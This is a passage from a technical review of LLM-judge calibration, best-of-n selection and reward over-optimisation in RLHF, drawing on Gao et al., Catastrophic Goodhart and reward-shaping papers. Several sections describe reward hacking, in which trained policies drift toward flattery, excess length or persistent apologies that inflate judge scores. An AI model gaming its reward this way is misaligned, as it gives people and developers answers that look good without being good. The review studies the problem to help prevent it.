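The correlation over the four responses is 0.84 because the judge correctly gives higher scores to answers to the easy prompt, but for each prompt it scores the worse response above the better one.

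Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four responses each. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. About 74% of the variance in scores and 81% of the variance in labels lay between prompts. From these figures, the part of the overall correlation that comes from differences within prompts is

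0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.06.

A judge with no ability to rank responses to the same prompt would therefore still have had an overall correlation of about 0.41.

Landesberg reports the share of the possible gain that the judge recovers:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice),

where each term is an average reference label. Choosing by the judge's score recovered 21.0%. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four.

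In the ideal case where scores and labels are normally distributed, recovery equals ρ, the correlation between them within prompts. If we measure both in standard deviations, a response with score S has an average label of ρS, so the winner's label averages ρ times the average highest score. Perfect selection would get the highest label, which has the same average as the highest score. In the earlier best-of-100 example, ρ was 0.71, and the winner's average label of 1.77 was 71% of the 2.51 that perfect selection would get.

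On this basis the judge should have recovered about 27%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Ties for first place have to be broken at random.

Isotonic calibration cannot separate responses with the same score, and in practice it made no difference to which response was chosen. Across five other judges, it raised the overall correlation by 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length raised recovery by 2.6 points, but where scores differed, they agreed with the labels 3.7 points less often. Length broke many ties, but not reliably in favour of the better response.

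A better judge made much more difference. The five judges scored responses to the same 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery also depends on how much the candidate responses differ. When Landesberg included deliberately poor responses in the 5,000-prompt test, recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at separating similar responses. In best-of-n sampling, the candidates usually come from one policy and are more alike. In a pilot with four new responses from Llama 3.3 70B to each of 24 prompts, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. GPT-5.2 supplied the pilot's reference labels,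 and 24 prompts are too few for a precise estimate.

### Whose labels, and whose scores?

Landesberg took the reference labels for the 5,000-prompt test from an earlier release and does not say who or what produced them. They are probably GPT-5's scores from the Arena benchmark, because the test and the benchmark have the same five policies, prompt source and number of prompts. GPT-5 labelled every response in that benchmark.

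Landesberg also names the same dated version of GPT-5 as the judge. If both descriptions are right, a correlation of 0.47 measures how well GPT-5 agrees with itself, perhaps under different instructions, and would be surprisingly low. GPT-5.2 reached a correlation of 0.87 with the same kind of label, and GPT-5 recovered 79.8% of the possible gain in a pilot with 40 prompts. Landesberg reports running the judge at temperature 0 (without randomness), a setting that was not available for GPT-5 when Landesberg and Narayan collected its labels.

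One possible explanation is that the main test used GPT-4.1-nano's stored scores from the Arena benchmark. When Landesberg compared GPT-4.1-nano with GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the 0.47 and 0.27 in the main test. But GPT-4.1-nano recovered only 2% in that comparison, so the results don't fully match.

The 21.0% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of GPT-5's ability to choose responses, and it probably does not measure agreement with people. The difference between overall and within-prompt correlation is better supported, since it also appears where the labels are objective. On 512 mathematics problems graded by correct answers, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems, and choosing the best of four responses recovered 32% of the possible gain. On 300 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings, choosing the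 better of two responses recovered 49.5% of the possible gain.

### Asking for a direct comparison

Some ties arise because the scale is too coarse to record a preference that the judge could express. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of responses by asking the judge, GPT-5, which response in each pair was better. Compared with scoring the responses separately, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference labels differed, direct comparison produced a winner 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Both recovery figures were raised by the inclusion of 500 easy pairs that contained an unhelpful response.

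This improvement did not extend to choosing the best of four by comparing every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, comparisons recovered 12.3% and separate scores recovered 26.2%. In the pilot with GPT-5, comparisons recovered 68.6% and separate scores recovered 79.8%. The comparisons also used at least twice as much text. The pilots are small, but developers should not assume that an advantage on single pairs will carry over to larger sets.

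Sood proposes calibrating comparisons instead of individual scores when the aim is to compare two policies. The reference label for a prompt is 1 if policy A's response is better, 0 if B's is better and ½ for a tie. The developer estimates the average label at each difference in scores, D, for instance with the curve

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)),

and averages it over all prompts to estimate A's win rate. Sood's fitted β of 4.26 means that a lead of 0.10 on the judge's scale corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. A win rate keeps its meaning even if the judge's scale drifts, but it does not show whether A wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

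The public Arena sample illustrates why Sood prefers comparisons. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of the responses a score of exactly 0.85, and its raw scores predicted GPT-5's labels slightly worse than a constant would have. But when GPT-4.1-nano gave two responses different scores, GPT-5 agreed about which was better 73.6% of the time. Most of these pairs were responses to different prompts, so the figure partly reflects how difficult the prompts were.

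Sood reports that the judge was 84.6% accurate when comparing responses to the same prompt, but this figure comes from only 26 pairs without a tie. In 18 of those pairs, one response came from the deliberately unhelpful policy, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right, which is the accuracy expected by chance.

### Sending some prompts to a stronger judge

A developer can also use the cheap judge for most prompts and pay for reference labels where they would improve the choice most. Landesberg found that the gap between the two highest scores was almost useless for selecting these prompts, because the top scores nearly always tied. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score worked better. With reference labels for a quarter of 500 prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals captured 26% of the improvement that an ideal selection would have made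 over a random one, while choosing by the gap in scores captured 5%. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time, but their widths still helped to identify prompts where a wrong choice would matter a lot.

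## Why does a calibration fitted once fail as the policy is optimised further?

The tests so far scored fixed policies or chose among a handful of responses. When a developer samples hundreds of responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, or trains the policy on the scores, the resulting responses tend to have scores that few of the human-labelled responses from the base policy reached. At those scores, the average label may stop rising, or fall. Training can also change which kinds of response earn a given score, so a 9 may no longer correspond to the same average label as it did for the base policy. More labels on the base policy's responses can show where the average label stops rising, but they can't show how scores will relate to labels after training.

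### Few labels at high scores

If the developer has labels for a random 250 of the base policy's responses, on average about 16 of them lie in the top 1/16 of scores, 2.5 in the top 1/100 and 0.25 in the top 1/1,000. In 78% of such samples, no labelled response comes from the top 1/1,000. Best-of-n selects mostly from these regions, because the highest-scoring of n responses falls in the top 1/n of the base policy's scores about 63% of the time.

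KL divergence gives a common measure of how far different methods move the policy. It is the average of log(π′/π₀) over the new policy's responses, where π′ and π₀ are the probabilities that the new policy and the base policy give to a response. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, let u be the winner's position among the base policy's scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The winner lies below u only if all n responses do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density at u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single random response. Best-of-n treats responses with the same score alike, so π′/π₀ equals this ratio. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner,

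KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if responses never tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it. For example, if a prompt has only one plausible answer, best-of-n returns that answer whatever n is, so the true divergence is close to zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a tighter estimate based on the chosen response's probability under the base policy.

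| Responses drawn, n | KL divergence, in nats | Labels in the top 1/n, of 250 | Chance that the winner outscores every labelled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 16 | 6% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

The chances in the last column are correct if the n responses and the 250 labelled ones are random draws from the same population. Each response is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that one of the n has it is n/(n + 250).

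Reinforcement learning can move a policy as far as picking the best of 60,000 responses to every prompt would, though nobody samples that many. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarisation, it could typically use reinforcement learning to reach a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. It also warns that "not all nats are equal", because the two methods can improve quality by different amounts at the same divergence.

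Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the average score. The policy that maximises the result has a simple form:

π′(response) ∝ π₀(response) × exp(S/β).

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. *CriticHack* (2026), a paper on rewards for robots, uses it to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify. In the earlier example, where labels and errors are both standard normal, the tilt shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards without changing its spread. At 10 nats the new policy's scores average 6.3, while the highest of 250 labelled scores is 4.0 on average. About 95% of the new policy's responses would score above 4.0.

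Isotonic regression predicts the value of its last step for all those responses. In the normal example, this only makes the prediction too low. A curve that is exact up to 4.0 predicts a label of 2.0 for every higher score, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses has an average label of 2.29. But if the average label dropped to zero above 4.0, the 250 labels would look the same and the curve would still predict 2.0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, that a good fit to the original responses doesn't guarantee a good fit to responses that were rare or absent among them.

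### Errors with heavy tails

Whether the average label keeps rising depends partly on how often very large errors occur. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. For example, an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses the model S = Y + e, in which a response's score S is its label Y plus an independent error e. A response with label y scores above a threshold t if its error exceeds t − y. At a threshold of 10, a response with a label of 0 needs an error above 10, and one with a label of 2 needs an error above 8. If the errors are standard normal, the better response is about 80 million times as likely to pass. If the probability of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, the better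 response is only (10/8)³ = 1.95 times as likely to pass. This ratio falls to 1.06 at a threshold of 100 and to 1.006 at 1,000.

Selection with heavy-tailed errors therefore stops favouring good responses as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average label above the threshold returns to the base policy's average:

E[Y | S ≥ t] → E[Y] as t → ∞.

Besides independence, the proof requires a slightly stronger version of heavy tails and labels whose tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. If the probability of larger errors instead falls faster than any exponential, and labels have no upper limit, the average label rises without limit.

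"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation ultimately produces no improvement. If the errors are independent, it cannot make the responses worse overall, because a higher label never makes a response less likely to pass the threshold.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies labels spread evenly between 0 and 1. When errors are exponentially distributed, which is between the light-tailed and heavy-tailed cases, the average label rises with the threshold and then levels off. When errors follow a power law, the average label rises and then falls back towards its starting value.

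The average label falls as the score threshold rises because, when a response needs a large power-law error to pass, that error tends to be much larger than necessary. In one example, the density of the error is proportional to x^(−3.5). Among responses that score above 2, those labelled 0 (bad) average 3.33 and those labelled 1 (good) average 2.67, so raising the threshold further tends to remove the good ones first.

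A high correlation between score and label gives little protection when the developer keeps only the top-scoring fraction. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the harm can begin when this fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. By this estimate, the developer can safely keep roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

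### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They construct it by making responses that score above some very high threshold far more common than before, though still rare.

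Suppose the base policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 100,000 then average 150,000, and one response in 10¹⁵ has such a score. A new policy that produces them once in 10,000 responses gains about 15 points in average score, at a cost of

0.0001 × log(0.0001/10⁻¹⁵) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0024 nats.

Choosing the better of two responses produces a divergence of 0.19 nats, about 80 times as much. The other 9,999 responses are as good as before, so if the extreme scores are due to error, the average label hardly changes. If the score is light-tailed, a small divergence can raise its average only slightly.

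The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing under a fixed penalty, in which case quality might grow too. The construction also fails for an AI judge that scores from 1 to 10, because no score can be high enough to make rare responses worthwhile.

One study tested whether the scores of two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy tails. It used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or parts of words), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normally distributed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails.

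Because random samples rarely include extreme cases, the paper also reports a search for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only about two points above Llama's average, and its probability under Llama was about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

This is inconclusive evidence against heavy tails in two fairly small models, because the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences. If reward models usually have light tails, independent noise cannot explain why the average label eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality.

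### Errors that depend on quality

If a judge's errors depend on the label, the average label can fall as the score rises, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every label. Kwa and colleagues give an example with standard normal labels. The judge scores a response exactly if its label is outside the range from −1 to 1, and otherwise adds a normal error with variance 4. A score of 1.7 often comes from a good response that the judge scored exactly. A score of 4 almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because labels near 4 are very rare.

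| Score | Average label |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 |

(Kwa and colleagues put the average label at extreme scores at 0. Direct calculation gives a slow recovery towards 1, because among the mediocre responses, those with labels near 1 need the smallest errors.)

Isotonic regression cannot represent this fall. With unlimited labels, it would pool the responses scoring from 1.1 to 10 and predict about 0.74 for all of them. That prediction is right on average for the base policy, because most of its responses above 1.1 score well below 3. A policy whose responses all score 4 would also get 0.74, although its true average is 0.29. The calibration fails here even though the labels cover the relevant scores, with about 13 of every 250 responses scoring above 3. A method that allows the curve to fall, such as binning or Landesberg and Narayan's two-stage calibration, could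 detect the problem with enough labels in that range.

Dependence between labels and errors is not always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if the two are jointly normal and labels vary more than errors, the average label keeps rising with the threshold, whatever the covariance. They call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and label among the selected responses falls to zero. By then, the remaining responses have such similar scores that the scores can hardly distinguish between them.

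In the other example, errors are heavy-tailed and low labels tend to come with large errors. Labels have a minimum of 0, the worst value, and an average of 1. Above a high threshold m, the average label falls roughly in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. The average label therefore approaches the worst possible value, and does so faster when the tail is lighter, because a given large error then implies a lower label. When errors are independent of labels, by contrast, lighter tails are safer.

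El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case, in which labels have no lower limit. At every label, the errors average zero and have the same small variance, but their tails are heavier for worse responses. As the threshold rises, the average label of responses scoring above it falls without limit. A developer who checked the mean and variance of the judge's errors at each label would find nothing wrong.

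### Reweighting by score alone

In all these examples, the relation between score and label stays fixed and the policy moves along it. For an ideal optimiser, this is exactly what happens within each prompt. Suppose that, for a given prompt, a new policy multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by a weight w(S) that depends only on its score. Then the average label at score s under the new policy is

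Σ π₀(y) w(s) Y(y) / Σ π₀(y) w(s) = Σ π₀(y) Y(y) / Σ π₀(y),

where both sums run over responses y with score s, and Y(y) is the average label of response y. The weight is the same for every term, so it cancels. The right-hand side is the base policy's average label at that score. E[Y|S] therefore stays the same for that prompt, however strong the optimisation.

The exponential tilt is a reweighting of this kind, and so is best-of-n if the developer breaks ties at random. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) relates the tilt to covariate shift, in which how often each input appears changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome does not.

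The result holds even if the judge has a systematic error. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), adding an unwarranted bonus of Δ to a response's score multiplies its odds relative to another response by exp(Δ/β) in the optimal penalised policy. If a judge adds 0.2 to long answers and β is 0.1, the odds of a long answer relative to an equally good short one are multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4. The new policy writes more long answers because it produces more high-scoring responses, among which long answers were already common. Their share at any given score is unchanged, and the average label at that score already reflects it.

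As noted earlier, a calibration pooled over many prompts can still go wrong when their difficulty varies. The weights differ from one prompt to another, so the mix of prompts at each score changes. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 50% of responses score 9 and people rate those responses 8 on average. On hard prompts, 10% score 9 and people rate them 6. Among all the base policy's responses that score 9, the average label is

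(0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.6 = 7.67.

If the developer keeps the best of 16 responses, the winner scores 9 on nearly every easy prompt and on 81% of the hard ones. The average label at a score of 9 is now (1 × 8 + 0.81 × 6) / 1.81 = 7.1. That average is still 8 for easy prompts and 6 for hard ones, but hard prompts now supply a larger share of the 9s, so the old calibration is more than half a point too high.

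### How training differs from reweighting

Training a neural network changes parameters that affect all its responses, so when high-scoring responses share a feature, the policy tends to produce it more often everywhere.

Suppose a judge gives 9 to two kinds of response to a prompt: sound answers, which people rate 8, and flattering ones, which people rate 5. If 80% of the base policy's 9s are sound, human ratings of its 9s average 7.4, and a calibration fitted to that policy predicts 7.4 for a score of 9. Best-of-n sampling from the base policy returns 9s more often but keeps the same mixture. Training may change the mixture. If half of the trained policy's 9s are flattering, their average human rating is 6.5, while the calibration still predicts 7.4. The error comes entirely from the changed mixture, since each individual response would get the same score and rating as before.

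There is reason to expect training to shift the mixture away from sound answers, although it could do the reverse. Flattery and extra length raise the score on many prompts, so those prompts all push the parameters in the same direction, whereas getting the facts right requires something different for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists longer answers, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning as complementary ways in which the score diverges from true quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to apologise persistently, and training collapsed.

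Training also produces responses that the base policy is so unlikely to write that a developer could collect labels from it for years without seeing one. The average label for base-policy responses that score 9 therefore contains no information about an unfamiliar kind of response with the same score.

### A calibration that held during training

A frozen calibration does not always fail quickly. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems. The reward came from their company's judge, which estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They had calibrated the judge by Platt scaling on 1,024 answers from four other models, labelled using an answer key rather than by people, and kept the calibration fixed for 100 training steps.

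Throughout training, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and the gap showed no sign of growing. When answers were grouped by score, the predicted probability differed from the share of correct answers by 0.074 on average. The policy's answers to a separate test grew longer, from 837 tokens to 1,056, but so did those of a model trained directly on the answer key. The extra length therefore probably reflects better mathematics rather than the policy learning to inflate the judge's score.

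The same calibration was less accurate when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model mostly failed. The judge's scores averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, compared with 36% in the calibration sample. A calibration tends to pull estimates towards the average of its sample, which would make scores too high on hard problems and slightly too low on easier ones. Both runs fit this pattern. Optimisation probably did not cause the error on the hard problems, since the model was already bad at them before training.

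The result shows that calibration can hold through a modest amount of training when the judge is much larger than the policy (26 billion parameters against 1.7 billion) and correctness is easy to define. It is weaker evidence about human judgements of welfare, because there are many more ways for a response to look good without being good. The experiment also used only one run for each reward, and the company was testing its own product.

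### Predictions that change what they predict

A calibration used for training influences the responses it is supposed to describe. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if acting on them changes the outcome. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank.

In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, each prediction rule f leads to its own distribution of data, D(f). For calibration, D(f) is the distribution of scores and labels for the policy trained with f. A calibration fitted once minimises the squared error on the base policy's data, but the developer needs one that is accurate on D(f). In this framework, f is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on D(f). A developer can look for such an f by repeatedly training a policy, collecting new labels and refitting the calibration.

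Whether the cycle settles depends on how strongly the policy reacts to the calibration. Suppose that when the calibration assigns a higher value, f(9), to a score of 9, training optimises harder for that score and the responses that receive it become more flattering. Let their average label after training be 10 − 0.5 × f(9), and suppose the developer restarts from the base policy each time. Starting from f(9) = 7.4, the successive averages are 6.3, 6.85 and 6.58, and they approach 6.67, where prediction and outcome agree. If the reaction is three times as strong, with an average label of 16.67 − 1.5 × f(9), the averages are 5.57, 8.31 and 4.2, and each correction overshoots by more than the last.

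Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under certain general conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when such conditions don't hold, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute.

Stability also concerns only the accuracy of the predictions. At the stable value of 6.67, the developer knows how good the 9s are, but the base policy's 9s were better, at 7.4. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes stable predictors, which retraining can converge to, from optimal ones, which have the lowest error once their own effects on the data are included. Even with the optimal predictor, the policy may serve people worse, because the predictor's objective is to predict labels, not to raise them.

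According to the same paper, deployment can change both the features used for prediction and the outcome for given features. Reweighting by score changes only how often each score occurs within a prompt, but training usually also changes the average label at each score. Deployment can also change the people who give the labels. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose users gradually came to prefer whatever it had shown them. The test used to choose between 100,000 versions of the recommender underestimated this effect. Test scores correlated at 0.8 with users' actual satisfaction across the versions, but the version with the highest test score achieved a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence of what happens in practice.

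## What happens when policies are trained on raw or transformed rewards?

Most research on over-optimisation builds on experiments that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They tracked quality throughout optimisation with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. Without it, they would have needed people to label responses from many intermediate policies.

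Gao and colleagues used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

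### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here *a* describes the initial improvement and *b* describes how quickly it reverses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

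The formulas show how far a policy can be optimised past the peak before the whole gain is lost. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the best-of-n formula, the peak gain is a²/(4b), so halving b doubles it. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data did not.

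Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and so gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

Policies trained with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold score at any given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

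### Why noise alone cannot explain the fall

The shrinkage formula given earlier implies that independent normal noise can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but cannot make the gold score fall.

Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart caused most of the fall. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. In other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

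In the best-of-n results, the winner's average gold score fell as more responses were drawn. Drawing more responses raises the winner's proxy score, so this fall could not have happened if, for every prompt, the average gold score at a given proxy score, E[Y|S], stayed level or rose as the proxy score increased. E[Y|S] must therefore decrease at high proxy scores for at least some prompts. Isotonic regression can only represent such a decrease as a flat top. The reinforcement-learning results don't support the same inference, because training can also change the average gold score at a given proxy score.

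One weakness of using the gold model in place of people is that reward models tend to resemble each other, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The proxies may therefore have shared some of the gold model's errors. If they did, the experiments would understate how far quality falls when people judge it.

### Equal accuracy, different outcomes

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy predicts the results of optimising against a reward model. They trained ten reward models based on Llama 3 8B, each with a different share of its training labels flipped at random. Each model then served as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured how much optimising against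 each proxy raised the gold score, as a share of the gain from optimising against the gold model directly.

More accurate proxies generally led to better outcomes. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But policies trained on equally accurate proxies could have very different outcomes.

Independent normal noise would not produce this result. If quality and noise are both normal and ρ is the correlation between score and quality, accuracy is

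1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and λ is ρ². An accuracy of 75% implies a ρ of 0.71 and a λ of 0.5, the values in the earlier best-of-100 example. All reward models with 75% accuracy would then lead to the same shortfall. The differences that Wen and colleagues found therefore point to other kinds of error, consistent with Gao and colleagues' falling curves.

The proxy's accuracy best predicted the outcome of reinforcement learning when the test compared top-ranked responses with middling ones, whereas for best-of-n, comparisons of middling with poor responses were more informative. Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-n does, so the proxy has to be right about the best responses.

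### What a transformation changes

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, which a strictly increasing transformation preserves, but training with a KL penalty also uses the distances between them. The ideal policy weights each response by exp(reward/β), as described earlier, so for two responses to the same prompt, it multiplies the base policy's odds by

exp((reward₁ − reward₂)/β).

Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, and halving every reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient β. A linear calibration therefore changes only the effective strength of the penalty. Only a nonlinear calibration can change which responses the policy favours at a given strength.

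Suppose a reward model gives three responses scores of 0, 5 and 10. With β = 1.25, each 5-point step multiplies the odds by e⁴, or about 55. Now suppose the calibrated values are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.72, and β is 0.1 to suit the smaller scale. The step from 0.30 to 0.70 still multiplies the odds by about 55, but the step from 0.70 to 0.72 multiplies them by only e^0.2, or about 1.2. The table shows the ideal policies if 80% of the base policy's responses score 0, 19% score 5 and 1% score 10.

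| Raw score | Base policy | Trained on raw scores | Trained on calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 25.3% | 87.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 72.7% | 5.6% |

Which policy is better depends on how good the responses that score 10 really are.

| True average label at a score of 10 | Policy trained on raw scores | Policy trained on calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
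| 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Because the calibration is flat at the top, the policy gains little by producing responses that score 10. This prevents most of the damage if those responses are worse than the calibration predicts, but it misses a chance to improve the policy if they are much better. Only 1% of the base policy's responses score 10, so a sample of 250 labels would include two or three of them, too few to distinguish these cases reliably.

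Even when the calibration is exactly right, the policy trained on raw scores has a slightly higher average label (0.71 against 0.67), but it has also moved much further from the base policy (3.1 nats against 1.3). At equal divergence from the base policy, training on calibrated scores gives at least as high an average label if the new policy only reweights each prompt's responses by score. The average label then equals the average of E[Y|S], and weighting by exp(E[Y|S]/β) gives the highest such average for its divergence. This theoretical case for calibrated rewards does not cover training that changes the mix of responses at each score, for example by replacing sound answers that score 9 with flattering ones that also score 9.

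A nearly flat top may not be flat enough if the penalty is weak. With β = 0.005, the increase from 0.70 to 0.72 again multiplies the odds by 55. Only a completely flat section, such as a step of an isotonic fit, removes the incentive at every β.

### The log-sigmoid transformation

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a nonlinear transformation of the reward from the goal that the trained policy should produce the responses the base policy would give, conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, this means weighting each of the base policy's responses by its probability of being good. The ideal policy weights responses by exp(reward/β), so when β = 1 the reward must be the logarithm of that probability.

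Reward models usually estimate the probability that people prefer response A to response B as σ(S_A − S_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If a good response is one that people would prefer to some comparison response with score S₀, the reward becomes

log σ(S − S₀).

Suppose people would prefer one response to the comparison response 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 10, although people would hardly notice the difference. The transformed reward multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. For responses much worse than the comparison response, the transformed reward is almost linear in the raw score, so training still strongly rewards improving them.

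Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful or harmless, using reward models trained on human preferences. For helpfulness, they set S₀ at about the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for each prompt. For harmlessness, they set it to the score of a stock refusal. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a larger version of PaLM 2 judged the results in place of people.

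Both evaluators preferred the policies trained on transformed rewards at every KL divergence tested. Comparing policies at equal divergence matters because the transformation also weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty. The transformed rewards led to fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also made the policies less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the raw rewards had encouraged.

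Neither part of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting S₀ made no difference, as expected, since S₀ is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting S₀ made the results worse. A reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero, so the curve flattened too early for some prompts and too late for others. Isotonic calibration fitted to S across all prompts would have the same problem.

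The transformation also helps when responses need several qualities at once. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the balanced response and 0.45 for the other. These are the chances that each response is both helpful and harmless enough, assuming the two judgements are independent for any given response.

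The log-sigmoid's probabilities come from the reward model's own scores, and nobody checks them against a labelled sample, so the transform is not a calibration. Even if the probabilities were accurate, the transformed reward would differ from a calibrated one. Raising the probability of a good response from 1% to 2% increases the transformed reward as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, whereas a calibrated reward would increase fifty times as much in the second case.

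### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use the estimated preference probability itself:

reward = σ(S − S₀).

They call this Preference As Reward, or PAR. S₀ is the score of a response from the starting policy to the same prompt. They average the result over ten such responses, although using one worked about as well. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. It rises fastest where the new response scores about the same as the starting policy's response, and flattens as the new score rises further above S₀.

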